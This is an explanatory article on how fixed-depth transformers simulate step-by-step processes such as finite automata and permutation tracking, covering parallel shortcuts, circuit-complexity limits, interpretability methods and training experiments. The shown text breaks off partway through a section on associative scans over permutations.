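# Parallel shortcuts in transformers: how networks of fixed depth solve step-by-step problems

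## Step-by-step problems and networks with a fixed number of layers

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It processes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a fixed number of layers to predict the next token. Many problems seem to require a machine that works through them one step at a time. A person tracking which cup hides the ball after a series of swaps, or adding up a long column of figures, goes through the steps in order, and an ordinary program runs a loop once for each step, so more steps take more time. A transformer answers after the same number of layers whether there were ten steps or a thousand, and it often answers correctly.

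A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve some long step-by-step problems because the chain of steps has a shallow equivalent, a way to reach the same result by doing most of the work in parallel. Researchers have trained small transformers on puzzles of this kind and examined the insides of large language models to find out which equivalents the models learn and where those equivalents fail.

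### What one layer does

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that later models modify. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 512 in the original base model) and adds a code for the token's position. Every layer then updates all the vectors in two stages.

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes a score against every position it can read from, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions. The layer in effect copies from a single position when nearly all the weight falls there, and takes an average when the weight is spread evenly. In a language model, each position can read only from itself and earlier positions. The feedforward part then applies the same small function to the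 vector at each position separately. The layer adds both results to the vectors it received and passes the sums to the next layer.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to prediction, with no intermediate text written out. Depth is the number of layers the network applies in sequence during that run. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, but layer 5 cannot begin until layer 4 has finished, so any computation that uses one layer's result must happen in a later layer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states that information travels at most L steps through L layers in one pass. A longer input adds positions to process in parallel but no layers.

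"One step per layer" is a simplification, since a layer performs several elementary operations in a row. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts these operations, allowing sums and products of only two numbers at a time. Adding up T numbers in pairs takes about log2(T) rounds, so an attention layer becomes slightly deeper as the input grows. The paper's upper bound for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model, is 4,370 + 8·log2(T) serial operations for T tokens. Making the input 32 times as long, from 1,024 tokens to 32,768, raises that bound by less than one per cent, from 4,450 to 4,490.

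A fixed number of layers limits the serial steps inside the network, but it does not directly limit how many steps of the original problem one layer can replace. In principle, a single enormous layer could store a table of every possible input and its answer, but for a sequence of 100 on-or-off symbols the table would need 2^100 entries. Theorists therefore study networks of fixed depth whose width grows only moderately with the input, and some problems are beyond what these networks can solve. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku as an example. Many blanks in an easy puzzle can be filled in independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so extra processors do not help. Planning may be hard in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a standard form of planning that shallow circuits cannot solve in general if widely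 believed conjectures are true.

These results rest on unproved conjectures. They also concern the worst case, so a parallel method may still solve most of the instances that occur in practice, or give an answer that is close enough. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports a theorem that does not depend on the conjectures. Under this theorem, an L-layer transformer cannot carry out a certain chain of L function applications, each applied to the result of the one before, if its number of attention heads times their size times their numerical precision is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the prompt length. The theorem establishes a limit in principle but has little bearing on real models. With two layers the exponent is 1/256, so even if that product were only 1,000, the theorem would apply only to prompts of at least 10^768 tokens.

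### Recurrent networks and written-out steps

A recurrent network isn't limited to a fixed number of sequential steps. It keeps one stored state and updates it at every input by the same learned rule, computing each new state from the previous state and the new input. Each update must wait for the one before it, so a thousand inputs require a thousand sequential updates. Such a network can follow a step-by-step procedure literally if it has learned the rule for a single step, but the waiting makes it slow. Vaswani and colleagues gave up recurrence largely because it prevents parallel work within a training example. A recurrent layer needs a number of sequential operations proportional to the length of the input, while an attention layer needs a constant number.

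A transformer can make up for its fixed number of layers by writing out intermediate steps as text before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes input to the next forward pass, so a result from the top layer can re-enter at the bottom, and T written tokens give T passes in a row. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that with T such steps, a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit (a network of elementary logic gates) of size T can solve. In the paper's experiments, the written steps greatly raised accuracy on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, such as composing permutations, and the shallowest transformers gained most.

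Computational shortcuts matter where neither remedy is available, within a single forward pass.

### A light switch pressed many times

A light is off at the start, and a sequence of symbols controls its switch: 1 means "press the switch" and 0 means "leave it alone". The task is to determine whether the light is on at the end. There are at least three ways to do this for the sequence 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1.

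- **One symbol at a time.** The light goes on, stays on, goes off, on, stays on, goes off, stays off, goes on. That is eight steps for eight symbols, and it is how a recurrent network would naturally proceed.
- **By counting.** There are five presses, five is odd, so the light is on. An attention layer that spreads its weight evenly supplies the count, and the feedforward part converts it to odd or even. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, show that one transformer layer is enough for this.
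- **By pairing.** Each pair of neighbouring symbols either flips the light or leaves it as it was. The four pairs here come to flip, same, flip, flip. Combining these in pairs gives flip, same, and combining once more gives flip. Eight symbols take three rounds, a thousand take ten, a million take twenty.

Pairing works because the combined effect of the steps does not depend on how they are grouped, a property mathematicians call associativity. Counting also requires that the order of the steps not matter. This is true for presses of a light switch, but not for the moves of a car that can drive forward or make a U-turn, an example from the web page accompanying Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023). The car's position depends on when it turned, so a count of its moves and turns is not enough to locate it.

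All three methods give the same answer for every sequence when carried out correctly, so if a network has learned one of them perfectly, it is impossible to tell which one from its answers alone.

### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Liu and colleagues call the counting and pairing methods shortcuts because these methods need far fewer serial steps than the procedure they replace. The word has an older, less favourable meaning in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the usual tests but fails under other conditions. In a small demonstration, a network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the locations and ignored the shapes. It did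 very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the objects.

An in-distribution test uses new examples drawn in the same way as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that were rare or absent in training, such as a moon in a star's corner or a sequence longer than any seen before. Geirhos and colleagues note that an in-distribution test cannot distinguish a rule about shape from a rule about location or one that counts white pixels, because all three pass.

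A computational shortcut, such as pairing the presses of a switch, is an exact solution that saves serial steps. A statistical shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass under them, is a rule that fits the training data through a regularity that may not hold elsewhere. A network can also combine the two. For example, it might count presses but learn which counts are "odd" and "even" only for those that were common in training. Its general method is correct and saves steps, but it will fail on a sequence with an unusual number of presses. Liu and colleagues also note that a partly learned computational shortcut can behave as a statistical one.

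Some networks use a bag of heuristics, which is less orderly than a count or a tree of pairs. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) defines a heuristic as a narrow rule that detects a pattern in the input and raises the scores of matching answers. The paper describes one unit in a language model that becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Given 226 − 68, it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, along with the scores of the other numbers in the range. A bag of heuristics is a large collection of such rules whose summed effect picks the answer. It suits a shallow network well because many of the rules can operate in parallel.

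### How researchers tell which solution a network uses

A network can reach high accuracy with any of these solutions, so finding out which one it uses requires looking inside it or testing it on unusual inputs. Researchers have four main tools for this, and each can mislead when used alone.

Probing means training a small classifier to read some quantity from a network's activations, the vectors it computes on the way to its output. For the light switch, one might probe for the number of presses so far, or for the joint effect of the last four symbols. These intermediate quantities are more informative than the on-or-off state in the last layer, since every solution ends with that state. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews what can go wrong. For example, the probe may learn to compute the quantity itself instead of reading it from the activations. To check for this, Hewitt and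 Liang train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it still scores well, it has memorised its examples. Simple linear probes tend to pass this control, while more flexible ones tend to fail it.

Even a sound probe shows only that information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions information that is left over from earlier processing and that later layers never use. Networks also encode properties they don't need. In the synthetic experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task.

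Activation patching tests directly whether a network uses the information in its activations. The experimenter replaces some activations in one run with those from a run on another input and checks whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the output moves towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The two sentences share their language and grammar, so patching a component that handles only those does not change the output.

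Putting activations from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while the reverse swap tests whether they are necessary to keep it. If a network needs two parts together, restoring only one does not recover the answer, but damaging either one ruins it. If the parts can substitute for each other, damaging one may change little because the other makes up for much of the loss. Any result holds only for the kinds of input tested. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found, in models of up to six billion parameters, that the conclusion can also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the input and measures the change.

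Probing and patching can give conflicting results. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied both to a 12-layer transformer that counted objects in simple images without error. In the final layers, probes read the total with over 90 per cent accuracy from the image patches containing objects, yet swapping those patches left the prediction unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered the total poorly, but swapping a patch could change an answer from one to two. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap in a nine-billion-parameter language model, using a probe for true and false statements. Removing the features that the probe shared with the model's own behaviour flipped up to 27 per cent of outputs, while removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent. A claim that a network "represents" some intermediate step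 is therefore much weaker when it rests on a probe alone.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. It is less precise than patching because a component may carry several kinds of information, and ablation destroys them all. It can also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so a failure is weak evidence about how the network normally works. Ablation is most useful for checking a finished explanation. Nikankin and colleagues used patching to locate the parts of a model that mattered for arithmetic, and probes to find where the answer became readable. They then replaced everything outside those parts with averages to see whether the model still answered correctly. Success in such a check shows that the selected parts are sufficient on the tested prompts, but not that they are the smallest such set or what procedure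 they carry out.

Out-of-distribution tests can be run without access to a network's internals. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on switch sequences in which half the symbols were presses, then varied that proportion. The transformers' accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from half, while a recurrent network's stayed perfect. This drop fits a network that counts presses, and was trained on few examples with very high or very low counts, better than one that updates the state symbol by symbol. But different faults can produce the same errors. For example, a transformer may fail on long inputs because its training didn't include the codes for later positions, whatever rule it has learned. Passing one out-of-distribution test also doesn't guarantee that a network will pass another.

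The answers to two larger questions depend on what these methods find in particular networks. One is whether trained networks search internally, meaning that they generate candidate options, evaluate them and select one. The other is whether training has a speed prior, meaning that among the programs that fit the data, it tends towards those that need less computation.

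## Simulating finite automata in a few layers

The light switch is a small example of a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads symbols one by one and changes state by a fixed rule. Finite automata can carry out any procedure that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as checking that brackets match, up to some maximum nesting, or tracking a Rubik's Cube as its faces turn. Liu and colleagues used these machines to study how few layers a transformer needs to reproduce a step-by-step process exactly, and whether ordinary training produces a network that does it.

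### The simulation task

A semiautomaton consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols Σ, and a transition function δ, which gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. It starts in a state q_0, reads the symbols σ_1, σ_2, …, σ_T, and moves from state to state by the rule

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t).

A full automaton also has an output, such as accepting or rejecting the sequence, but this section focuses on the states. The light switch has states 0 (off) and 1 (on), with δ(q, 0) = q and δ(q, 1) = 1 − q.

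A network simulates a semiautomaton at length T if it outputs the correct sequence of states q_1, …, q_T for every possible input of that length. A transformer with T layers could do this one step at a time, with layer t carrying out step t. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a series of networks, one for each length T, that simulate the semiautomaton with depth o(T), meaning that depth divided by T approaches zero as T grows. A depth of log2(T) or 10√T qualifies, but T/2 does not.

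The definition alone allows some impractical solutions. One is the giant lookup table. Another splits the sequence into √T chunks of √T symbols and gives each chunk its own layer, which looks up the chunk's combined effect. For 100 binary symbols, this takes ten layers with about a thousand entries each, which is manageable, but for 10,000 symbols each layer needs 2^100 entries. The interesting shortcuts therefore also keep the network's width polynomial in T and in the numbers of states and symbols.

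### Composing moves instead of following states

The paper's first theorem is that every semiautomaton has a shortcut of logarithmic depth. A network that stored only the current state at each position would have to compute the states one after another. The construction avoids this by storing, for a stretch of input, the state that each possible starting state would lead to.

A walker moves along three squares in a row, numbered 1 to 3, with a wall at each end. The move R can be written as the list [2 3 3], because it takes the walker from square 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, and the wall keeps a walker on 3 in place. The move L is [1 1 2]. Doing R and then L gives [1 2 2], and doing R twice gives [3 3 3]. These are the two halves of the sequence R L R R, and applying the first list and then the second gives [3 3 3]. The walker therefore ends on square 3 from any starting square, and calculating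 this doesn't require the walker's position at the halfway point.

In the transformer, each position starts with the list for its own symbol. In the first layer, attention fetches the list from one position back and the feedforward part composes the two lists, so the result covers two symbols. The second layer fetches from two positions back, the third from four, and so on, doubling the number of symbols covered each time. For a sequence of T symbols, after log2(T) layers, rounded up, every position holds the combined effect of all symbols up to that point, which determines the automaton's state there. A sequence of 100 symbols takes seven layers. Computer scientists call this an associative scan or parallel prefix sum. Each layer needs only two attention heads, and the feedforward width grows with the square of the number of states.

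A layer could also combine k lists at a time instead of two, which would lower the depth to the base-k logarithm of T. But the feedforward width would then grow exponentially in k, as Liu and colleagues explain on their web page, so the number of layers means little unless the width is also limited.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, point out three ways the theorem's networks differ from real ones. The networks need different weights for each input length, rely on special position codes, and omit residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Merrill and Sabharwal built a version that avoids these differences and uses a single set of weights for all lengths. For an input of n symbols, it repeats a block of eight layers log2(n) times, rounded up, and then applies nine final layers. If the repeated layers may differ from one another, 4·log2(n)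 + 5 layers are enough, with the logarithm again rounded up.

Rearranging the second formula shows that, for any finite automaton, a transformer with d layers can be given weights that simulate it on sequences of up to 2^((d−9)/4) + 1 symbols. That comes to about 54 symbols for 32 layers and about 220,000 for 80. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, roughly double what its formula yields.) These lengths are guaranteed, but a better construction might handle longer sequences, and for many automata one does.

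### Counters and memory

A single layer can simulate the light switch by counting presses, but only because their order doesn't matter. The second theorem shows that a constant number of layers can also simulate a much larger class of automata, in which order matters, if each automaton is broken into simpler parts.

A web page by Liu and colleagues gives the example of a car on a circular road with four stations. The input D drives the car one station ahead, and U turns it round. Suppose it starts at station 0, facing forwards, and the inputs are D D D U D D U U D. As with a light switch, the direction depends only on whether the number of U's so far is even (forwards) or odd (backwards). Each D then counts as +1 if the car is facing forwards and −1 if it is facing backwards. Here the sum is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 and there are three U's, so the car ends at station 0, facing backwards. A transformer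 can find the directions, attach the signs and sum them modulo 4 in a few layers, however long the trip.

Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that such decompositions exist for a very wide range of automata. The decompositions are similar to the prime factorisation of whole numbers. Two kinds of elementary part are enough for the class of automata considered here.

- **A counter** adds up its inputs modulo some number, as a clock face does. Even attention provides the sum, and the feedforward part converts it to a remainder.
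- **A memory unit** keeps the last symbol written to it and ignores everything earlier. Attention provides this by putting all its weight on the most recent write.

The parts form a cascade. Each part reads the original input and the states of the parts before it, just as the car's position counter uses the car's direction. The number of parts depends on the automaton, not on the input length. One transformer layer can simulate either kind of part, so the network that Liu and colleagues construct has the same depth for sequences of any length.

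The result covers solvable automata, which are roughly those whose reversible moves can be broken down, in stages, into counters. The constant depth can still be very large. The general bound on depth grows like |Q|²·log|Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. For the car's eight states, this gives 192 layers if the unstated constant factor is one. A tree of pairs would need fewer layers than that for any sequence shorter than 2^192 symbols. The bound on width is worse, with a term that grows doubly exponentially in the number of states. Some automata, including the car, do much better than the general bound.

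The Krohn-Rhodes theorem also guarantees that a decomposition exists but does not give a practical way to find it, and some related questions about automata are known to be extremely hard to compute. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect training to succeed.

### The walker and the walls

The paper improves greatly on the general bound for one family of automata, called gridworlds. The one-dimensional gridworld studied here is a longer version of the walker's row, with n squares and the moves L and R. The walls seem to make a step-by-step calculation necessary, because the effect of a sequence of moves depends on where the walker starts. With four squares, L L R R and L R L R both take a walker from square 3 back to square 3. From square 1, the first sequence leads to square 3 and the second to square 2.

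The solution is to find the last time the walker was at a wall. Earlier moves no longer matter, and no later move was blocked, so adding the later moves to the wall's position gives the current square. For example, if a walker on four squares starts at 1 and makes the moves R R R R L, it is last at a wall after the fourth move, at square 4. One step left from there is square 3.

Liu and colleagues prove that two layers can do this for any length and any number of squares. The first layer computes running sums of the moves, and the second uses them to locate the last visit to a wall. This two-layer construction relies on max-pooling, which takes the largest of several values and is not part of a standard transformer layer. Without max-pooling, the depth can stay constant if the feedforward width grows exponentially with n, or the width can stay proportional to n if the depth grows with log(n).

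### Why some automata resist constant depth

No one knows a constant-depth solution for automata that are not solvable, and there is good reason to think none exists. The argument uses two classes of problems from Boolean circuit theory.

TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length, but each gate may read any number of inputs. Some are majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, and these let the circuit count. Furst, Saxe and Sipser showed in 1984 that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size cannot solve even the light switch problem with only AND, OR and NOT gates.

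NC1 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth is proportional to the logarithm of the input length and whose gates each read only a small fixed number of inputs. Combining steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, is a typical NC1 method. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists believe NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved it.

Barrington showed in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. A constant-depth method for tracking five shuffled cups would therefore give a constant-depth method for every NC1 problem. The fourth theorem of Liu and colleagues uses this result to show that, unless TC0 and NC1 are the same, no transformer of constant depth and polynomial width can simulate a non-solvable automaton on long enough sequences. The theorem assumes that the network's numbers have about log(T) bits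 of precision, since a single number of unlimited precision could encode an unlimited amount of computation. The smallest non-solvable group is A5, the 60 orderings of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The group of all 120 orderings of five objects, S5, is also non-solvable, but S4, the group of all 24 orderings of four objects, is solvable.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved a matching limit for transformers with logarithmic precision, which can solve only problems in TC0. They link this limit to the high degree of parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at scale, and they expect any equally parallel architecture to have similar limits.

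Adding depth is an efficient way past this limit. Merrill and Sabharwal show in their later paper that a fixed-depth transformer remains within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length, or if it writes a chain of thought whose number of steps grows only with log(n). A depth that grows with log(n), in contrast, is enough to simulate every finite automaton and to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph of n points. It is probably not enough for some other problems that ordinary programs solve quickly, such as evaluating an arbitrary logic circuit.

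These limits concern inputs that grow without bound. At length 100, seven layers of pairing can handle A5 exactly, so none of these theorems rules out a 12-layer transformer doing the same.

### Shortcuts that training finds

To test whether training produces such solutions, Liu and colleagues chose 19 semiautomata, including counters, gridworlds, nested brackets and permutation groups. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 1 to 16 layers. Each training example was a random sequence of 100 symbols, labelled with the correct state at every position. They used 600,000 to five million training sequences, depending on the task. More than 10^30 sequences were possible, so a network could not succeed by memorising them.

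For each of the 19 tasks, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences with at least one network depth. The table compares the best and median runs for six of the tasks.

| Task | 4 layers: best / median | 8 layers: best / median | 16 layers: best / median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch | 100 / 80.9 | 99.7 / 84.9 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Walker on nine squares | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
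| Car with four stations | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Orderings of four objects (S4) | 27.1 / 22.9 | 72.5 / 43.6 | 99.9 / 97.8 |
| Even orderings of five objects (A5) | 46.7 / 30.5 | 100 / 99.4 | 100 / 100 |
| All orderings of five objects (S5) | 19.7 / 16.5 | 51.8 / 37.6 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

These scores are averages over positions, so a network that scores 99 per cent still gets about one state wrong in each sequence of 100. The experiments therefore show very accurate simulation, but not the perfect simulation that the theorems describe. Liu and colleagues suggest one likely source of the remaining errors. In their constructions, the feedforward part has to memorise the remainder for each possible count, so a network may get the remainder wrong for an unusual count that did not appear in training.

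The best and median runs can differ widely even on a simple task. In theory, one layer can solve the light switch task, but the typical run with eight layers reached only about 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Three independent light switches were harder. The best run scored 100 per cent with ten layers but only 80.6 per cent with 16, and the median at 16 layers was 48.4 per cent. Some runs also lost accuracy as training went on. The existence of a shallow solution is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular run will find it.

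Harder automata generally needed more layers, as the theory suggests, but non-solvable groups did not always need more than solvable ones. A5, which is not solvable, passed 99 per cent accuracy with seven layers, while the solvable group S4 needed 13 and A4, a solvable subgroup of A5, needed ten. Liu and colleagues suggest that A5 may be easier than A4 because it is larger and its labels carry more information. The tasks also allow different numbers of moves, three for A5 and eight for S4. The experiments were not designed to distinguish constant from logarithmic depth, which would require testing more than the single sequence length of 100.

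Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million A5 sequences of up to 1,024 symbols and recorded the last position at which accuracy was at least 95 per cent, taking the best of several runs. Across depths from 6 to 24 layers, the results fitted the line d = 4.8·log2(n) − 15.8, where d is the depth and n the length reached. Doubling the length requires about five more layers, close to the four required by their construction. On this line, 12 layers reach about 55 symbols and 24 layers about 310.

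Increasing the width helped far less than adding layers. At six layers, each doubling of the width let the network handle only about seven more symbols. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of about 2^49 to handle the 310 symbols that a 24-layer network can. That figure is only illustrative, since it extrapolates from four widths. Still, the contrast between depth and width is what we would expect if the deeper networks combine steps over successively longer stretches. The fit doesn't establish that they do, because other methods could need a similar number of layers. Identifying the method requires looking inside networks trained on permutations.

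Liu and colleagues examined the attention heads of a four-layer network trained on the gridworld task. One first-layer head spread its weight evenly, as it would to add up moves. In the last layer, some heads put nearly all their weight on a single earlier position, often the walker's last visit to a wall. According to the web page, these patterns helped the researchers find the two-layer construction. The evidence is limited because an attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not what the network does with the information. The researchers did not test the heads by patching, do not claim that their networks match the constructions in the proofs, and could interpret only a few simple models.

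In *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers*, Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues (2024) extended the tree of pairs from machines with a short list of states to weighted automata, which keep a vector of real numbers as their state and multiply it by a matrix for each symbol. This class includes hidden Markov models, a standard tool for modelling sequences. Matrix multiplication is associative, so the matrices can be multiplied in pairs, and about log(T) layers are enough to approximate the result to any desired accuracy. For a tree-shaped input, the required depth follows the height of the tree, which is logarithmic only if the tree is balanced.

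Rizvi and colleagues took ten automata from a public competition and trained transformers with two to ten layers to simulate them on sequences of length 64. The transformers reached the target error on six of the automata, using between two and eight layers, where the theory suggests about six. They never reached it on the other four, and neither the number of states nor the size of the alphabet explained which ones failed.

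### When the counts are unfamiliar

The accuracies so far come from tests that resemble the training data. On other data, a network that solves the light switch by counting may fail because it meets counts it never saw in training. In a sequence of 100 fair coin flips, the number of heads averages 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. A count of 80 is six standard deviations above the average, and the chance of reaching it is about 1 in 1.8 billion. A network trained on five million such sequences will almost certainly never meet that count at any point in a sequence. The method "count the presses, then take the remainder modulo 2" is still correct, but the network has had no example to learn from that shows whether 80 is odd or even.

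The rule for the remainder also doesn't automatically extend beyond the range of the training data. The feedforward part consists of simple units whose response bends at a few places, so outside that range its output tends to continue in a straight line, while the right answer keeps alternating between 0 and 1. In theory, units with a periodic response would solve this problem.

A recurrent network needs to learn much less. Its rule has four cases, one for each combination of two states and two symbols, and ordinary training data contain each case millions of times. The count over 100 symbols has 101 possible values, many of which never occur in the training data.

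Rare counts would explain why accuracy dropped when Liu and colleagues varied the proportion of presses. Their training sequences had 40 symbols, and the test proportions ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, a typical sequence has 38 presses, and fewer than one in a billion training sequences have that many. The recurrent network that stayed perfect in the same test was a single-layer LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common type.

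The transformer did worst on test sequences whose number of presses was far from 20, which agrees with the counting explanation. The failure at low counts needs a further explanation, because every training sequence passes through low counts near its beginning. The network probably also learned to associate counts with positions. For example, a count of 5 is normal at position 10 but very rare at position 40. Shifting the position codes by a random amount during training weakened that association, and accuracy at low counts improved considerably.

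The result also makes it less likely that this network uses a tree of pairs. In a tree, each intermediate result is either "flip" or "same", and the rule for combining them has only four cases, so unusual proportions should harm performance less. This evidence is indirect, since the network could have learned an imperfect tree or a mixture of methods.

### Longer sequences and missing labels

Accuracy also dropped steeply on sequences longer than those used in training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 40 symbols and tested them on up to 128, both on the light switch and on nested brackets. The LSTM again made no errors. Part of the transformers' trouble came from position codes that did not occur in training. Randomly shifting the codes during training helped a good deal, as did removing them, but neither made the networks perfect. On the walker's task, the usual wave-shaped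 codes and a simple code proportional to position gave similar accuracy at length 40, but the wave-shaped codes were clearly worse at length 80. Later experiments compare transformers with recurrent and looped networks at much greater lengths.

Transformers were also more sensitive than the LSTM to missing labels in training. When Liu and colleagues revealed the correct state only at randomly chosen positions, the transformer still did well on the light switch. On S5, its accuracy fell as the labels became rarer, while the LSTM's stayed perfect. Transformer accuracy stayed high when every position had a label but the labels were incomplete, giving only the first object in the current ordering, or only whether the walker stood at a wall. The best transformers predicted this partial information with at least 99.6 per cent accuracy on sequences of 40 symbols.

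Based on these failures, Liu and colleagues argue that a partly learned computational shortcut can become a statistical one. The network relies on a quantity, such as the count, that does not appear in the original step-by-step process, and its answers are reliable only for values of that quantity that were common in training.

### Writing the states down

The paper's remedy is to train the transformer to work step by step with a scratchpad, a form of chain of thought. During training, the network receives the input symbols and states interleaved, as σ_1, q_1, σ_2, q_2 and so on, and learns to predict each state from what comes before it. At test time it generates the states itself, one at a time, so each prediction requires only the previous state and the current symbol.

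Scratchpad training alone brought no improvement in the tests on longer sequences. A transformer can ignore the written states and keep computing every state from the full list of inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore added a recency bias, which favours the latest symbol and state by lowering attention scores for distant positions. With scratchpad training and the recency bias together, the transformer matched the LSTM's perfect accuracy on unusual proportions of 1s and on longer sequences.

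This loses the parallel speed that made the shortcut attractive, because the network now has to make T predictions in a row for T symbols. Liu and colleagues left open whether training can produce a solution that is both shallow and reliable on unfamiliar data. They suggest that the tree of composed moves, the construction behind their first theorem, may be a useful starting point.

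## Tracking a sequence of permutations

Liu and colleagues proved that a shallow transformer can simulate any finite automaton by composing moves in a tree, but they did not show that trained networks do this. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for the tree in language models they had trained to follow a row of objects through 100 rearrangements. Some models showed signs of using it, while others combined it with a quick count.

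### Permutations and parity

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. In the list notation used for the walker's moves, [2 3 1] moves the object in position 1 to position 2, the one in position 2 to position 3 and the one in position 3 to position 1. Composing two permutations means doing one and then the other. The walker's walls cancel the effect of earlier moves, but a permutation never puts two objects in the same place, so it erases nothing. The first permutation in a sequence therefore matters as much as the last.

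S3 is the group of all six orderings of three objects, and S5 is the group of all 120 orderings of five. The task is to read a sequence of permutations from one of these groups and give the order of the objects after each step.

Every permutation can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and its parity is odd or even depending on the number of swaps. For example, [2 1 3] is odd because it takes one swap, and [2 3 1] is even because it takes two. A sequence of permutations has odd parity if it contains an odd number of odd permutations, and even parity otherwise. This is the light switch problem again, with each odd permutation counting as a press of the switch and each even one as no press. A shallow network can therefore find the parity of the result, which rules out half the possible orderings, three of the six in S3 and 60 of the 120 in S5.

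S5 interests theorists because Barrington's result implies that every problem in NC1 reduces to tracking a sequence of its permutations. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) notes that these problems include ones as different as following a finite automaton and evaluating a Boolean expression.

However, S5 may not be typical of what language models have to track. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state tracking into four levels, each corresponding to an operation on variables in a program. From easiest to hardest, these are setting a constant once, overwriting a variable with a new value, updating a variable based on its current value (as in x = x + 3), and swapping two variables. S5 belongs to the hardest level, and the paper argues that the easier levels may be more representative of real tasks.

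### Four candidate methods

Li and colleagues describe four methods that a transformer might use. The sequential method composes the permutations from left to right, adding one in each layer.

The parallel method uses a fixed number of layers for sequences of any length. It works for S3 because the six orderings of three objects correspond to the possible positions and directions of a car on a circular road with three stations. A swap turns the car around, and a rotation of all three objects moves it one station ahead, so the few-layer solution for the car also tracks the orderings. No such method is known for S5.

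The associative method is the tree of composed moves, also called an associative scan. The table shows it for eight permutations of three objects. The three layers fetch lists from one, two and four places to the left, respectively. A list stays unchanged if there is no list that far to its left.

| Position | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [2 1 3] | [2 1 3] | [2 1 3] | [2 1 3] |
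| 2 | [1 3 2] | [3 1 2] | [3 1 2] | [3 1 2] |
| 3 | [2 3 1] | [2 1 3] | [1 2 3] | [1 2 3] |
| 4 | [3 2 1] | [2 1 3] | [3 2 1] | [3 2 1] |
| 5 | [1 3 2] | [2 3 1] | [3 2 1] | [2 3 1] |
| 6 | [3 1 2] | [3 2 1] | [2 3 1] | [1 2 3] |
| 7 | [2 1 3] | [3 2 1] | [2 1 3] | [2 1 3] |
| 8 | [3 1 2] | [1 3 2] | [2 3 1] | [1 3 2] |

At position 8, the first layer composes [2 1 3] with [3 1 2] and gets [1 3 2], the joint effect of permutations 7 and 8. The second layer fetches the joint effect of permutations 5 and 6, [3 2 1], from position 6 and gets [2 3 1] for the last four. The third fetches the joint effect of the first four, [3 2 1], from position 4 and gets [1 3 2] for all eight. The first object is back where it started, and the other two have swapped places. The last column gives the correct order after every step, though no layer processed the steps in sequence.

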